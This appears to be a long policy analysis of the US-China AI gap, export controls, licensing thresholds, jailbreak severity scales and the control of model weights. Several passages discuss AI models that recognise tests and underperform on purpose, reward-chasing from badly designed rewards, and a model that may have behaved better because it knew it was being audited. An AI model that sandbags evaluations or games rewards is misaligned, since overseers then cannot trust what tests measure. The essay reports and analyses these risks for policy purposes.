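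The July test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 covered only cyber abilities. UK AISI and CAISI gave it 41 known vulnerabilities in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which was running code of its own choosing on the target, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. In the simulated network attack described earlier, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The testers did not say how far Kimi K3 lags overall, and their estimate of its cyber ability has a wide margin of error because it is based on a single benchmark.

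CAISI does not seem to have published anything on Kimi K3.1 Pro, which followed in October. Inc. Russia reported that Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from that model's training data, so a low score on a hacking test would partly reflect the company's caution.

### How a gap in scores becomes a gap in months

CAISI combines the benchmarks with the statistical method described earlier and reports ability on a scale where 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task:

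ratio of odds = 10^(difference in points / 400)

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. GPT-5.5 had about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek had a 50% chance of solving, and about a 61% chance if DeepSeek's chance was 10%.

CAISI converts the gap into months by finding when American models were at the same level. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. American models had therefore gained roughly 460 points in eight months, or 58 a month. CAISI's margin of error for DeepSeek was 28 points either way, or about two weeks of progress at that rate.

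The choice of benchmarks matters much more. V4 Pro looked about two months behind American models on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own report, but eight months behind on benchmarks that others chose.

Models also come out at irregular intervals, so a Chinese model rarely has the same score as an earlier American one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 describes three solutions: measure the lag from the American model scoring just above the Chinese model, measure it from the one scoring just below, or draw smooth trend lines and measure the lag between them. The blogger prefers trend lines, which CAISI's charts also include.

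The lag in months can also shrink while the gap in ability stays the same, if models are improving faster. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, found that the best models had gained 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, an 8-point gap would be a lag of almost seven months. But in 2026 Epoch AI found that an average gap of 8 points between open-weight and closed models was a lag of only four months, probably because progress had sped up. The blogger thezvi made the same point in *On Kimi K3*. He put that model four to six months behind, and said that the number of months had fallen but each month now contained more progress.

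### Do public benchmarks mislead?

Kimi K3 came out on July 16 to headlines such as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). It had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a popular test of website coding, in which people vote for the result they prefer. But on the hardest problems of FrontierMath, a set of expert mathematics questions, it scored about 39%, while some American models scored close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*.

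Some summary figures are also easy to misread. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index for 2026 put the best American and Chinese models only 2.7% apart. A percentage difference that small can still represent many months of progress, especially if the test includes questions that nearly every good model answers correctly.

Critics who distrust public benchmark scores have a good case, since developers can train for well-known benchmarks, but these critics draw different conclusions from it. Public scores probably overstate how capable Chinese models are, as CAISI's private tests suggest. Measuring the American lead by release dates may also understate it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, and it adds about two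 months to the American lead for this reason.

Most careful estimates of the gap still fall within a fairly narrow range. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. According to The Decoder, UK AISI put the gap for open-weight models, many of them Chinese, at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. The gap may have been widening again in November 2026. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, from Tom's Hardware, suggested it could reach nine months and noted that Fable 5.2 scored 65 on one widely followed index, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47. But the company behind the index had just changed its method, which accounted for part of the difference.

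### What could explain a lag of about seven months?

Effective chip controls are one explanation. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that the controls had substantially slowed China even though officials enforced them late and badly. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese developers and favors stricter controls, says a shortage of computing power is what limits them.

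The lag could also come from a shortage of money. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese startups lacked computing power because of both export controls and limited capital (Chan).

Talent seems a weaker explanation, since more than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their first degrees in China and a growing share stay there to work. Research culture may matter more. A Chinese AI leader quoted in eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* said his colleagues were experts at getting the most out of a few chips but were not willing to take the risks needed to invent the next approach.

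A lag of this size might also be the time it takes to copy. Epoch AI says ideas spread from rich laboratories to poor ones through gossip, job changes and public clues. It notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein model, within seven months. If followers generally need about half a year to catch up with a leader, China might trail by about that much with or without chip controls.

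People who think the controls have failed face a similar problem. A small lag could mean that Chinese companies don't need American chips, or that they got those chips by smuggling, by renting, or by buying before the rules tightened. The first would be a reason to drop the controls, and the others would be reasons to enforce them. Thezvi objects that people respond to every strong Chinese model by proposing to sell China more chips, which would help it build better models.

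RAND also offers a reason not to judge the controls by flagship models. The controls can hold back a whole industry more easily than they can stop an individual training run. A company that is short of chips can concentrate them on one important model and cut back elsewhere, perhaps by running fewer experiments or serving fewer customers. A shortage would therefore show up last in the best Chinese model, which is the one CAISI tests.

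### What chip counts and training estimates add

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, has tried to separate some of these causes. According to ChinaTalk, the institute estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how models' abilities have grown with computing power in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. The institute thinks distillation shortens the lead by about 6.5 months. The remaining 6.5 months match the lag that testers observe.

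There is little evidence on how much distillation helps, so the match is less impressive than it looks. But the figures allow a rough calculation. A factor of sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of computing power corresponds to a little over three months of lag. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports the same institute's estimate that remote access supplies nearly a quarter of China's computing power and smuggled chips another fifth. If China lost all its remote access and replaced none of it, the lag would grow by about 1.4 months. Losing the smuggled chips as well would bring the increase to almost three months.

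That calculation assumes an even loss across companies and a steady return on computing power. For a company that trains mostly on rented chips, the effect would be far larger.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tentatively estimates that the controls make computing power about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. It also cites reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies did in 2025. Using the conversion above, the higher price corresponds to about two months and the lower spending to about six and a half months.

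Taken literally, this makes money about three times as important as the controls. But Chinese companies also spend less because they can't buy the chips they want. Alibaba, for example, got permission for less than a tenth of the H200s it wanted, so its budget was evidently not the only limit. The controls therefore cause some of the spending gap, though nobody has shown how much.

Estimates of the number of operations used in training also suggest a shortage. The figures below come from Epoch AI, which calls its numbers for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative.

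| Model | Country | Released | Training operations | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | US | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Grok 4 | US | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | US | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | China | August 2025 | 3.6 × 10^24 | 139 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145 |

Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with about a fifth of the operations OpenAI had used for GPT-4 more than two years earlier, and got a much better model. A company with plentiful chips would probably have trained a larger one. A lag in ability is a poor measure of a chip shortage, because Kimi K2 Thinking came within 5 points of GPT-5 with about a sixteenth of the operations. Moonshot may have achieved this through better engineering, by learning from American models, or both. Its 2026 models are much bigger, so the comparison may have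 changed.

### What Chinese developers say, and the test that began in November

The remote access rule comes closer to an experiment because it threatens one source of computing power without affecting China's engineers and investors. Moonshot prefers to rent computing power from overseas providers. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters story in The Business Times, reports that the company expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas access entirely. A source told Reuters that chips available in China could not make up the difference. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, has also told analysts that training of its models will slow, according to Hindustan Times.

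These statements are better evidence than a benchmark score because they identify the missing input. But Reuters' sources were anonymous, the delays are mostly predictions, and a Chinese executive who warns of a shortage may be hoping for government help.

The effect of the chip rule is hard to isolate because American companies tightened their defenses against distillation at about the same time. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers. It now hides its models' full reasoning, and ChinaTalk cites the company's early estimate that its defenses have cut the data available to distillers by 90% to 99%. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, but one person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the release was delayed partly because of the distillation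 defenses, and that the chip rule could push it into 2027.

In an interview for VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan suggested a way to tell the two effects apart. Distillation mostly helps with post-training, the later stage that improves a model at particular tasks, so blocking distillation should slow the smaller updates first. Restricting remote access should slow pretraining, the large initial training runs needed for new flagship models. If Chinese companies keep releasing updates through 2027 but their flagships come late, the chip rule is the more likely cause. A clear answer is unlikely before the middle of the year because the rule gives existing data centers a grace period.

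### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Even controls that work now could fail later if they push China to build its own chips. In The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, Zhang Yi, founder of the Chinese research firm iiMedia, called the November rule "an accelerator" for domestic alternatives, although he also expected acute short-term pressure. Executives at Tencent and Alibaba have told investors that Chinese developers will rely more on domestic chips.

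Li (2026) reported in *Kimi K3 under fire, part 3* that Chinese officials have presented Kimi K3 as proof of indigenous innovation, though some Chinese developers were skeptical. Moonshot depends on overseas providers, so it probably trained the model on rented American chips, which would make K3 a poor example of self-reliance in hardware. The White House accused the company of using restricted Nvidia chips and distilling an Anthropic model. Moonshot credits the model's performance to changes in its architecture.

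Domestic chips are improving but remain a bottleneck. Blablová and Rahman (2025) found in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Chinese hardware was closing the gap on several measures but still faced major obstacles. One is memory. The Chinese manufacturer CXMT has started making a type of memory that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, and manufacturing problems make four-fifths of its output unusable, according to Hindustan Times. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows the industry, told VOA that 2027 would be critical for learning whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

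The self-reliance argument is plausible over ten years but weak over two. It also overstates the effect of American policy. Beijing was already limiting H200 imports to help Chinese chipmakers, and it would probably support them even if the United States dropped every control, though Chinese customers would then be less eager to switch to domestic chips.

### Can Commerce judge its own policy?

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also writes the chip rules and approves exceptions to them. The press release for CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation included a statement from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that "American AI dominates". Lutnick also oversees BIS, and a finding that Chinese models lag far behind supports both parts of its China policy by making the restrictions look effective and sales of H200s look safe.

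There is little sign that this has distorted the measurements. CAISI's estimates of six and eight months are close to those of Epoch AI, which has no chip policy to defend, and UK AISI put its name to the Kimi K3 results. CAISI has also published findings that favor Chinese models. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and that none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. However, outsiders can't repeat the private tests, on which Chinese models do worst.

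Political control over publication worries me less as a source of false numbers than as a source of missing ones.

The administration has already stopped reports on American models, and it could just as easily withhold a report showing that a Chinese model had caught up. Readers would then see a steady lag because the exceptions were never published.

CAISI's reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 measure the lag but sensibly don't attribute it to the chip controls, since benchmark scores can't identify the cause. BIS's files, which the public seldom sees, would help more because they show who applied for chips, how many BIS approved and what conditions it set. An outside body such as the Government Accountability Office could compare the files with CAISI's scores and independent estimates of training operations.

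Better measurement would not settle the political question of how large a lead is enough. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, asked people in Washington this question, and none had a clear answer (Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). Without one, an official can cite a lead of any size as a reason for tighter controls.

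## Could a test result decide which models need a license?

A test result could decide which models need a license, but the rule would probably need a simpler first screen, because companies have to know early whether they are covered. A developer can plan how much computation to use for a model, but can't measure the model's abilities until the model exists, or the strength of its safeguards until people have attacked them.

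### Compute, capability and safeguards

| Where the line is | Who can check it, and when | How a developer could get around it | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, such as 10^26 operations | The developer, before training. Outsiders need its records. | Train a large model for internal use and sell a smaller one trained on its answers | Dangerous models need less compute and slip under the line. |
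| Measured capability, such as half of a set of hacking tasks solved | Testers, once they have a nearly finished model without safeguards | Submit an early version, or one with poor tools | Ordinary models cross the line, and the tasks become too easy. |
| Safeguard strength, such as expert hours needed to find a serious jailbreak | Testers, with the final version in the last weeks before release | Block the techniques testers are known to use and little else | Attackers improve, so an old pass means less. |

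Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended compute thresholds in 2024 as a way to choose which models to test, not which to ban. The most capable language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, so a high threshold spared small companies. A few months later, Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that lawmakers were relying on the scale of pretraining just as developers turned to "reasoning", in which a model does more computation for each answer, and that a count of training operations leaves this computation out.

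In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for its successes. A reply to that post points out that, because McCandlish said only "most", the Mythos and Fable models could have exceeded 10^26. ECCN 4E091, which used the same threshold, would therefore not have covered most of the year's Claude models, though it might have covered the two that Commerce restricted.

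Anthropic has argued since June for a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs of training compute in rules for large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third every year, lowering the threshold tenfold would offset about two years of such improvement. A low threshold is tolerable if crossing it only triggers a test, but much less so if it triggers a license requirement. BIS would also have to rely on the company's own records. Developers usually keep their compute figures secret, and McCandlish said outsiders had overestimated Anthropic's.

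Capability thresholds are closer to what the government cares about, but the measurements are rough. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates them by how long their hardest software tasks would take a human programmer. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. If the threshold had been 24 hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether the model was above it.

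Tests also become less useful as models improve. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark on which AI systems went from about 20% to nearly perfect scores in fifteen months, and says Mythos Preview was already near the limit of what METR could measure. The whole industry also eventually passes a fixed threshold. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. At the 14 points a year mentioned earlier, the best models would pass a threshold 10 points above their current score in under nine months. BIS would have to keep raising the threshold or require licenses for products that anyone could get elsewhere.

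The June dispute shows how hard it would be to apply a licensing threshold based on safeguards. UK AISI had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards for single questions but had not done so reliably for long attacks. A license rule would have to specify which kind of failure counts and how long skilled people must try before the model passes.

### Three models and three lines

Suppose BIS has to choose among a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, a capability threshold of 50% on a set of hacking tasks, and a safeguard threshold of 100 expert hours. Model P has 2 trillion parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, which took 2.4 × 10^26 operations by the formula used earlier. Model Q has 500 billion parameters and was trained on the same amount of text, which took 6 × 10^25 operations, and its developer used another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. Model R has 1 trillion parameters and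 was trained on 25 trillion tokens.

| Model | Training operations | Hacking tasks solved | Hours to a serious jailbreak | License under compute line | License under capability line | License under safeguard line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2.4 × 10^26 | 35% | 10 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Q | 8 × 10^25 | 70% | 300 | No | Yes | No |
| R | 1.5 × 10^26 | 60% | 20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the aim is to keep foreign spies from getting help with hacking, the compute line restricts P, the model that would help them least, and leaves the most helpful model unrestricted. The safeguard line also restricts P, even though jailbreaking it would give an attacker very little.

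A rule that requires both high capability and weak safeguards would cover only R. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, describing a similar combination as the aim of the company's draft bill. Requiring both makes sense for API access but would be a mistake for exports of weights, because whoever received Q could remove the safeguards and have the most dangerous of the three models.

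### Perplexity as a yardstick

In late 2026 the two leading developers argued in public about a fourth measure, which a company can take earlier than a capability test and which responds to better training methods. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22 by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare models by how well they predict text they have not seen. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss, or log-perplexity, is

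loss = −(average of log(probability of the correct token))

Lower scores are better. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 was the first to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If the scores use natural logarithms, the probability these models typically gave the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. These steps look small, and Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be.

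Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross these limits until they could understand and monitor their models to an agreed standard. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman endorsed the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Pachocki's proposal did not set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

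The proposal is about slowing development, not licensing exports, but the timing of its test would help a licensing office a great deal. Developers can measure loss at the end of pretraining, before reinforcement learning and well before release, so a company would have time to apply for a license.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but listed three drawbacks of using it to set a limit, the first being that loss does not register reinforcement learning. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives the figures for OpenAI's models, with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

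| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let o3 through, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan as saying that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

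Kaplan also argues that loss is easy to manipulate. A developer could worsen its score without making the product worse, either by changing how it winds down training or by letting the format of the test text differ from what the model has seen. Customers don't pay for low loss, whereas to look weaker on a capability index, the company would have to sell a worse model or lie. This argument is at least as strong for export licenses, where a bad score would give the company access to foreign customers.

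The remaining drawback is that a cap on pretraining would push developers toward smaller base models with heavier reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this is riskier, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. He cites Anthropic's automated audits, in which the large Fable 5.2 scored lower for misaligned behavior (2.67) than the small Haiku 5.5 (3.19). He admits this evidence is preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may simply have behaved better for the auditors.

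Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity misses gains from reasoning and that different companies' scores are hard to compare. Thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that companies divide text into tokens differently, which changes the score. NIST could fix much of the comparison problem by keeping a secret collection of text and scoring every model on it per character instead of per token. But it would need each base model, which developers rarely release, and no choice of text would reveal o3's extra ability.

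Perplexity still looks better than compute as an early warning because it reflects better data and methods as well as bigger training runs. A METR employee quoted by thezvi took that view in a personal capacity. Kaplan would keep perplexity as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. An export rule would naturally work in a similar way. A company would know to expect a test when its model reached a low compute threshold or a set loss figure, and the test result would determine whether the company needed a license.

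### How a test could enter export law

The most conventional way would be to add an entry to the Commerce Control List with a test score as its technical parameter, as total processing performance (TPP) is for chips. Exporters normally classify their own products, so they would need to be able to run the test themselves. The entry would also have to specify how the test is run and scored. *Understanding AI Benchmarks* describes a score as depending on the model, its settings, the software around it and the scoring method. For example, the same model could fall below or above a 50% threshold depending only on how many attempts the rule allows.

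The law firm Mayer Brown suggested a temporary control in its analysis on Mondaq. Once BIS had identified the parameters of concern, it could publish them under ECCN 0Y521, a holding category for items that seem to need control but don't yet have their own entry. The Y stands for the product letter, so a model would go under 0D521 if BIS treated it as software and 0E521 if BIS treated it as technology. An entry lapses after a year unless BIS extends it or moves the item to a permanent entry. In January 2020, BIS used the category for software that helps train neural networks to analyze satellite images, and required a license for every country except Canada.

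A one-year entry would have been a better instrument in June than a letter to one company. Every developer could have seen the threshold, including OpenAI, which instead got a private request two weeks later. The one-year term also suits a test that may be obsolete in fifteen months. But BIS would have had to settle on parameters first, and in June it may not have had any. An entry would also leave open whether chatting with a hosted model counts as an export.

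Testing could also be a condition of a license. The January 2026 chip rule already makes approval depend on a report from an independent laboratory, and BIS could write something similar for models. For example, it could license foreign access to a model on condition that testers examine each major update and the company fixes any serious jailbreak within a week. BIS can tailor these conditions to the model and change them over time. But they help only after BIS has decided that the model needs a license, so they can't replace the line that determines which models need one.

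Finally, BIS can use a test result as evidence for an is-informed letter, which requires no published threshold. This is the fastest route but the worst for planning, because a developer learns where the threshold was only when it receives the letter.

### A line that developers cannot see

The classified cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409 already divides models into those above a threshold and those below it. The section of the order that creates the benchmark doesn't authorize mandatory licenses, but the benchmark would be an appealing trigger for them because it is secret. Developers can't train on questions they have never seen or design a model to score just under a number they don't know.

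Companies also can't plan, because they have to ask the government whether each model is covered. BIS could write a control list entry for "any model the NSA director has designated", but the public couldn't tell from the entry which models it covers. A company that disagreed with a designation would have trouble arguing that the test was wrong.

Some companies would also work out the secret threshold sooner than others. Suppose a company learns that a model scoring 60% on its own hacking tests is not covered and that its next model, at 68%, is. It now knows roughly where the threshold is. A company that releases a model every month could narrow the range quickly, while a startup that releases one a year would still be guessing. The public screen that De Mooy proposed would give up some secrecy, but the largest developers will soon have worked out what it reveals anyway.

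### Grading a jailbreak

Safeguard lines need an agreed way to tell a trivial jailbreak from a dangerous one, which officials and Anthropic lacked in June. On June 30 Anthropic published a draft scale that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond tools that are already widely available, including weaker models.
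- Breadth is the number of different offensive tasks the same technique unlocks.
- Ease of weaponization is how little skill and effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- Discoverability is how easily someone else could get hold of the technique.

The draft has no numerical scores, so suppose each criterion runs from 0 to 3. A security firm finds a way to make a model write working exploits for water plant control systems, which no other available model can do. The technique works on only two brands of equipment, takes a skilled person about 40 tries, and is known only to the firm. A month later, someone posts a script that automates it. Six months after that, an open-weight model can write the same exploits without any jailbreak.

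| Stage | Gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Sum of all four | Gain × sum of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm finds the technique | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Someone posts the script | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 21 |
| An open-weight model catches up | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 0 |

Simply adding the scores ranks the last stage as worse than the first, even though restricting the original model would achieve nothing by then. Multiplying by capability gain avoids this, because a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores zero, however easy it is. Amazon's finding would probably have scored close to zero, because Anthropic says every model it tried could reproduce the exploit. Officials who disagreed would at least have had to explain which criterion they scored differently.

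The score rose from 6 to 21 without any change in the model, so a severity scale is a poor way to decide in advance who needs a license. It would work better as a license condition that sets how quickly a company must report and repair a flaw. Anthropic proposed it for a similar purpose, and promises to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class. The draft does not address what a government should do at any score. BIS would also want someone else to do the grading, because the companies writing the scale sell or host the models it would be used to grade.

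### Tests that miss something or come too late

Even good testers may miss some of what a model can do. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, by thezvi, reports that UK AISI first tested an early version of Mythos Preview that turned out to be substantially weaker than the final one. A license rule can allow for this by treating a high score as decisive and a low one as provisional, with a second test of the final version. BIS could also set the license threshold somewhat below the level it considers dangerous, though some harmless models would then need licenses. For example, if testers typically miss 10 percentage points of ability and the danger level is 60%, the threshold should be 50%.

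Models that recognize tests are harder to deal with, and OpenAI expects them to become more common as loss falls. Testers can look for them by comparing different measures. If a new model has much lower loss than its predecessor but no better hacking score, testers should suspect that it is deliberately underperforming or that their tools are bad, and check again before they clear it. This comparison won't catch a model that hides only a little of its ability.

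Late test results matter more for exported weights than for API access, because a company can switch off access after a bad result, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall weights that have reached a foreign server. Switching off access still hurts customers. BIS could therefore require a finished test before weights leave the country, and let API access begin under a provisional license while testing continues. UK AISI had not finished its work on release day. Under such a rule, that would have been a reason to keep testing, but not necessarily to delay the release.

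### Would developers still cooperate?

A published link between test scores and licenses would change what developers do even before the government tests their models. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, some companies have written safety frameworks that specify in advance which capabilities would be intolerable without adequate safeguards and how test results affect the decision to release a model. If BIS adopted those thresholds for licensing, companies would probably make them higher or vaguer in the next versions. They might also run fewer tests of their own or record less.

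One remedy is to make refusing a test worse for a developer than failing one. BIS could presume that any model above a low compute threshold needs a license until testers have examined it. It already applies a similar presumption in the remote access rule, where a data center operator's refusal to identify its customers counts against the chip seller. This would address developers who openly refuse testing, but not those who cooperate half-heartedly.

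To get real help from developers, the government would have to make it safe for them to be candid with testers. It could promise that if testers find a flaw before release, the developer has two weeks to repair it before BIS considers any restriction. In the invented example from the discussion of separating testers and regulators, giving full access was worth $2 million to the developer but cost it $4 million on average, because one finding in ten led to a ban. If the repair period cut that to one in fifty, the expected cost would fall to $800,000 (0.2 × 0.02 × $200 million), less than the $2 million benefit. The promise should cover only flaws found before release, when no customer can yet exploit them.

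## Should model weights be controlled?

"Controlling weights" can mean any of three policies: requiring a license to send closed weights abroad, making companies protect their weights from theft, or forbidding companies to publish them. The case is strongest for requiring protection against theft and weakest for banning publication, at least while anyone can download strong Chinese models. Since the repeal of ECCN 4E091 in November 2026, US export law has had no general rule that does any of these things.

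Supporters of all three policies start with what someone can do once they have a model's weights. According to Just Security, a foreign adversary with the weights can run the model without restrictions, modify it for malicious purposes, or study it to build a competitor. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, adds that a developer can't take back weights it has released or see what people do with them.

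### Licensing exports of closed weights

A company rarely wants to hand over the weights of a closed model, because it makes its money by selling access to them. A license requirement matters mostly when the company's interests differ from the country's. For example, a developer close to bankruptcy might sell its weights to a foreign buyer, or a foreign government might demand a copy as a condition of entering its market. Such cases should be rare, so the requirement would burden companies little.

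The risk of a leak also grows with the number of sites that hold the weights. Suppose each site has a 2% chance of a leak in a given year. With 20 independent sites, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 33% (1 − 0.98^20), and a single leak is enough to lose control of the weights. Licensing lets the government limit the number of sites and set security conditions for each.

The main practical objection is that officials can't track a file the way they track a machine. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, argued after the June order that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, because inspectors rely on serial numbers and site visits. It was writing about access over the internet, and its argument is only partly right for weights. An inspector can confirm that none of a customer's 1,000 chips is missing by finding them all, but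 finding a file of weights doesn't show whether other copies exist.

Yet weights are useless without chips to run them. A model with 2 trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 4 terabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the model requires 50 H100s. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, it still needs 13. Anyone who wants to offer such a model to many users needs a data center, which inspectors can visit.

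A strict license policy also pushes customers toward other suppliers. NTIA notes that hospitals and banks value being able to run a model on their own machines, without sharing confidential data with the developer. Under 4E091, a Swiss hospital that wanted to run a leading American model this way could have expected a refusal, and it could have downloaded a Chinese model instead. BIS removed the whole entry, though it could have dropped only the presumption of denial and kept the license requirement, with security conditions.

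The January 2026 rule on chip sales to China retains some control of model weights. Cloud companies that receive the chips must promise not to transfer the weights of models trained on them, according to National Law Review.

### Protecting weights from theft

Export licensing does not prevent the theft of model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) describes five levels of security, each defined by the attackers it should be able to stop.

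| Level | Attackers the security should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

RAND thought SL5 was out of reach at the time, and that companies would need years of work and government help to achieve it.

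Some developers have improved their security since then. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protections with Claude Opus 4, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The protections were meant to stop criminal groups and corporate spies, but not a state that specifically targeted Anthropic.

Limits on outflow work because weights are large. A thief with an unrestricted one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy a two-terabyte model in about four and a half hours. At the cap of about 127 kilobytes per second described earlier, the same theft would take six months, which gives the company time to notice.

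RAND defines its security levels by what attackers can do, so a company's level can fall even if its defenses stay the same. Models that write working exploits give criminal groups some of the skills that only states used to have, so defenses that met SL3 in 2024 may not meet it now.

This policy avoids most of the objections to the other two. Customers keep their access, researchers can still publish, and a Chinese open-weight release doesn't make the policy pointless. However, it slows down a developer's own staff, and its benefit is partly temporary. If open-weight models match a closed one after six months, a thief gains about six months' use of its abilities, plus whatever the weights reveal about how the developer built it.

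Even so, the federal government has no general security standard for closed weights. The AI Diffusion Rule would have set one, but only for companies that used its exception to store weights abroad. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights. The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models.

### The exclusion for published information

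Open-weight releases aren't subject to export control because the EAR don't cover published software and technology. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, a file counts as published if it is posted on a public website, placed in an open library or handed out at an open conference. The exclusion also covers material, including datasets and algorithms, that an author sends to foreign co-authors or journal reviewers and intends to publish if the journal accepts it.

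The exclusion has two exceptions. Some published encryption software remains subject to the EAR, a remnant of 1990s controls. Certain files for making guns are also subject to the EAR if someone has posted them online in a form ready to load into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool.

The gun exception is the closer parallel to weights because it covers files that a machine can use directly. BIS controls those files even though its general rule would have treated them as published. BIS could add a similar exception for the weights of certain AI models, so the present freedom to publish weights depends on a regulation that the agency can amend. Whether the Constitution would allow such an exception is a separate question.

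### What NTIA found in 2024, and what has changed

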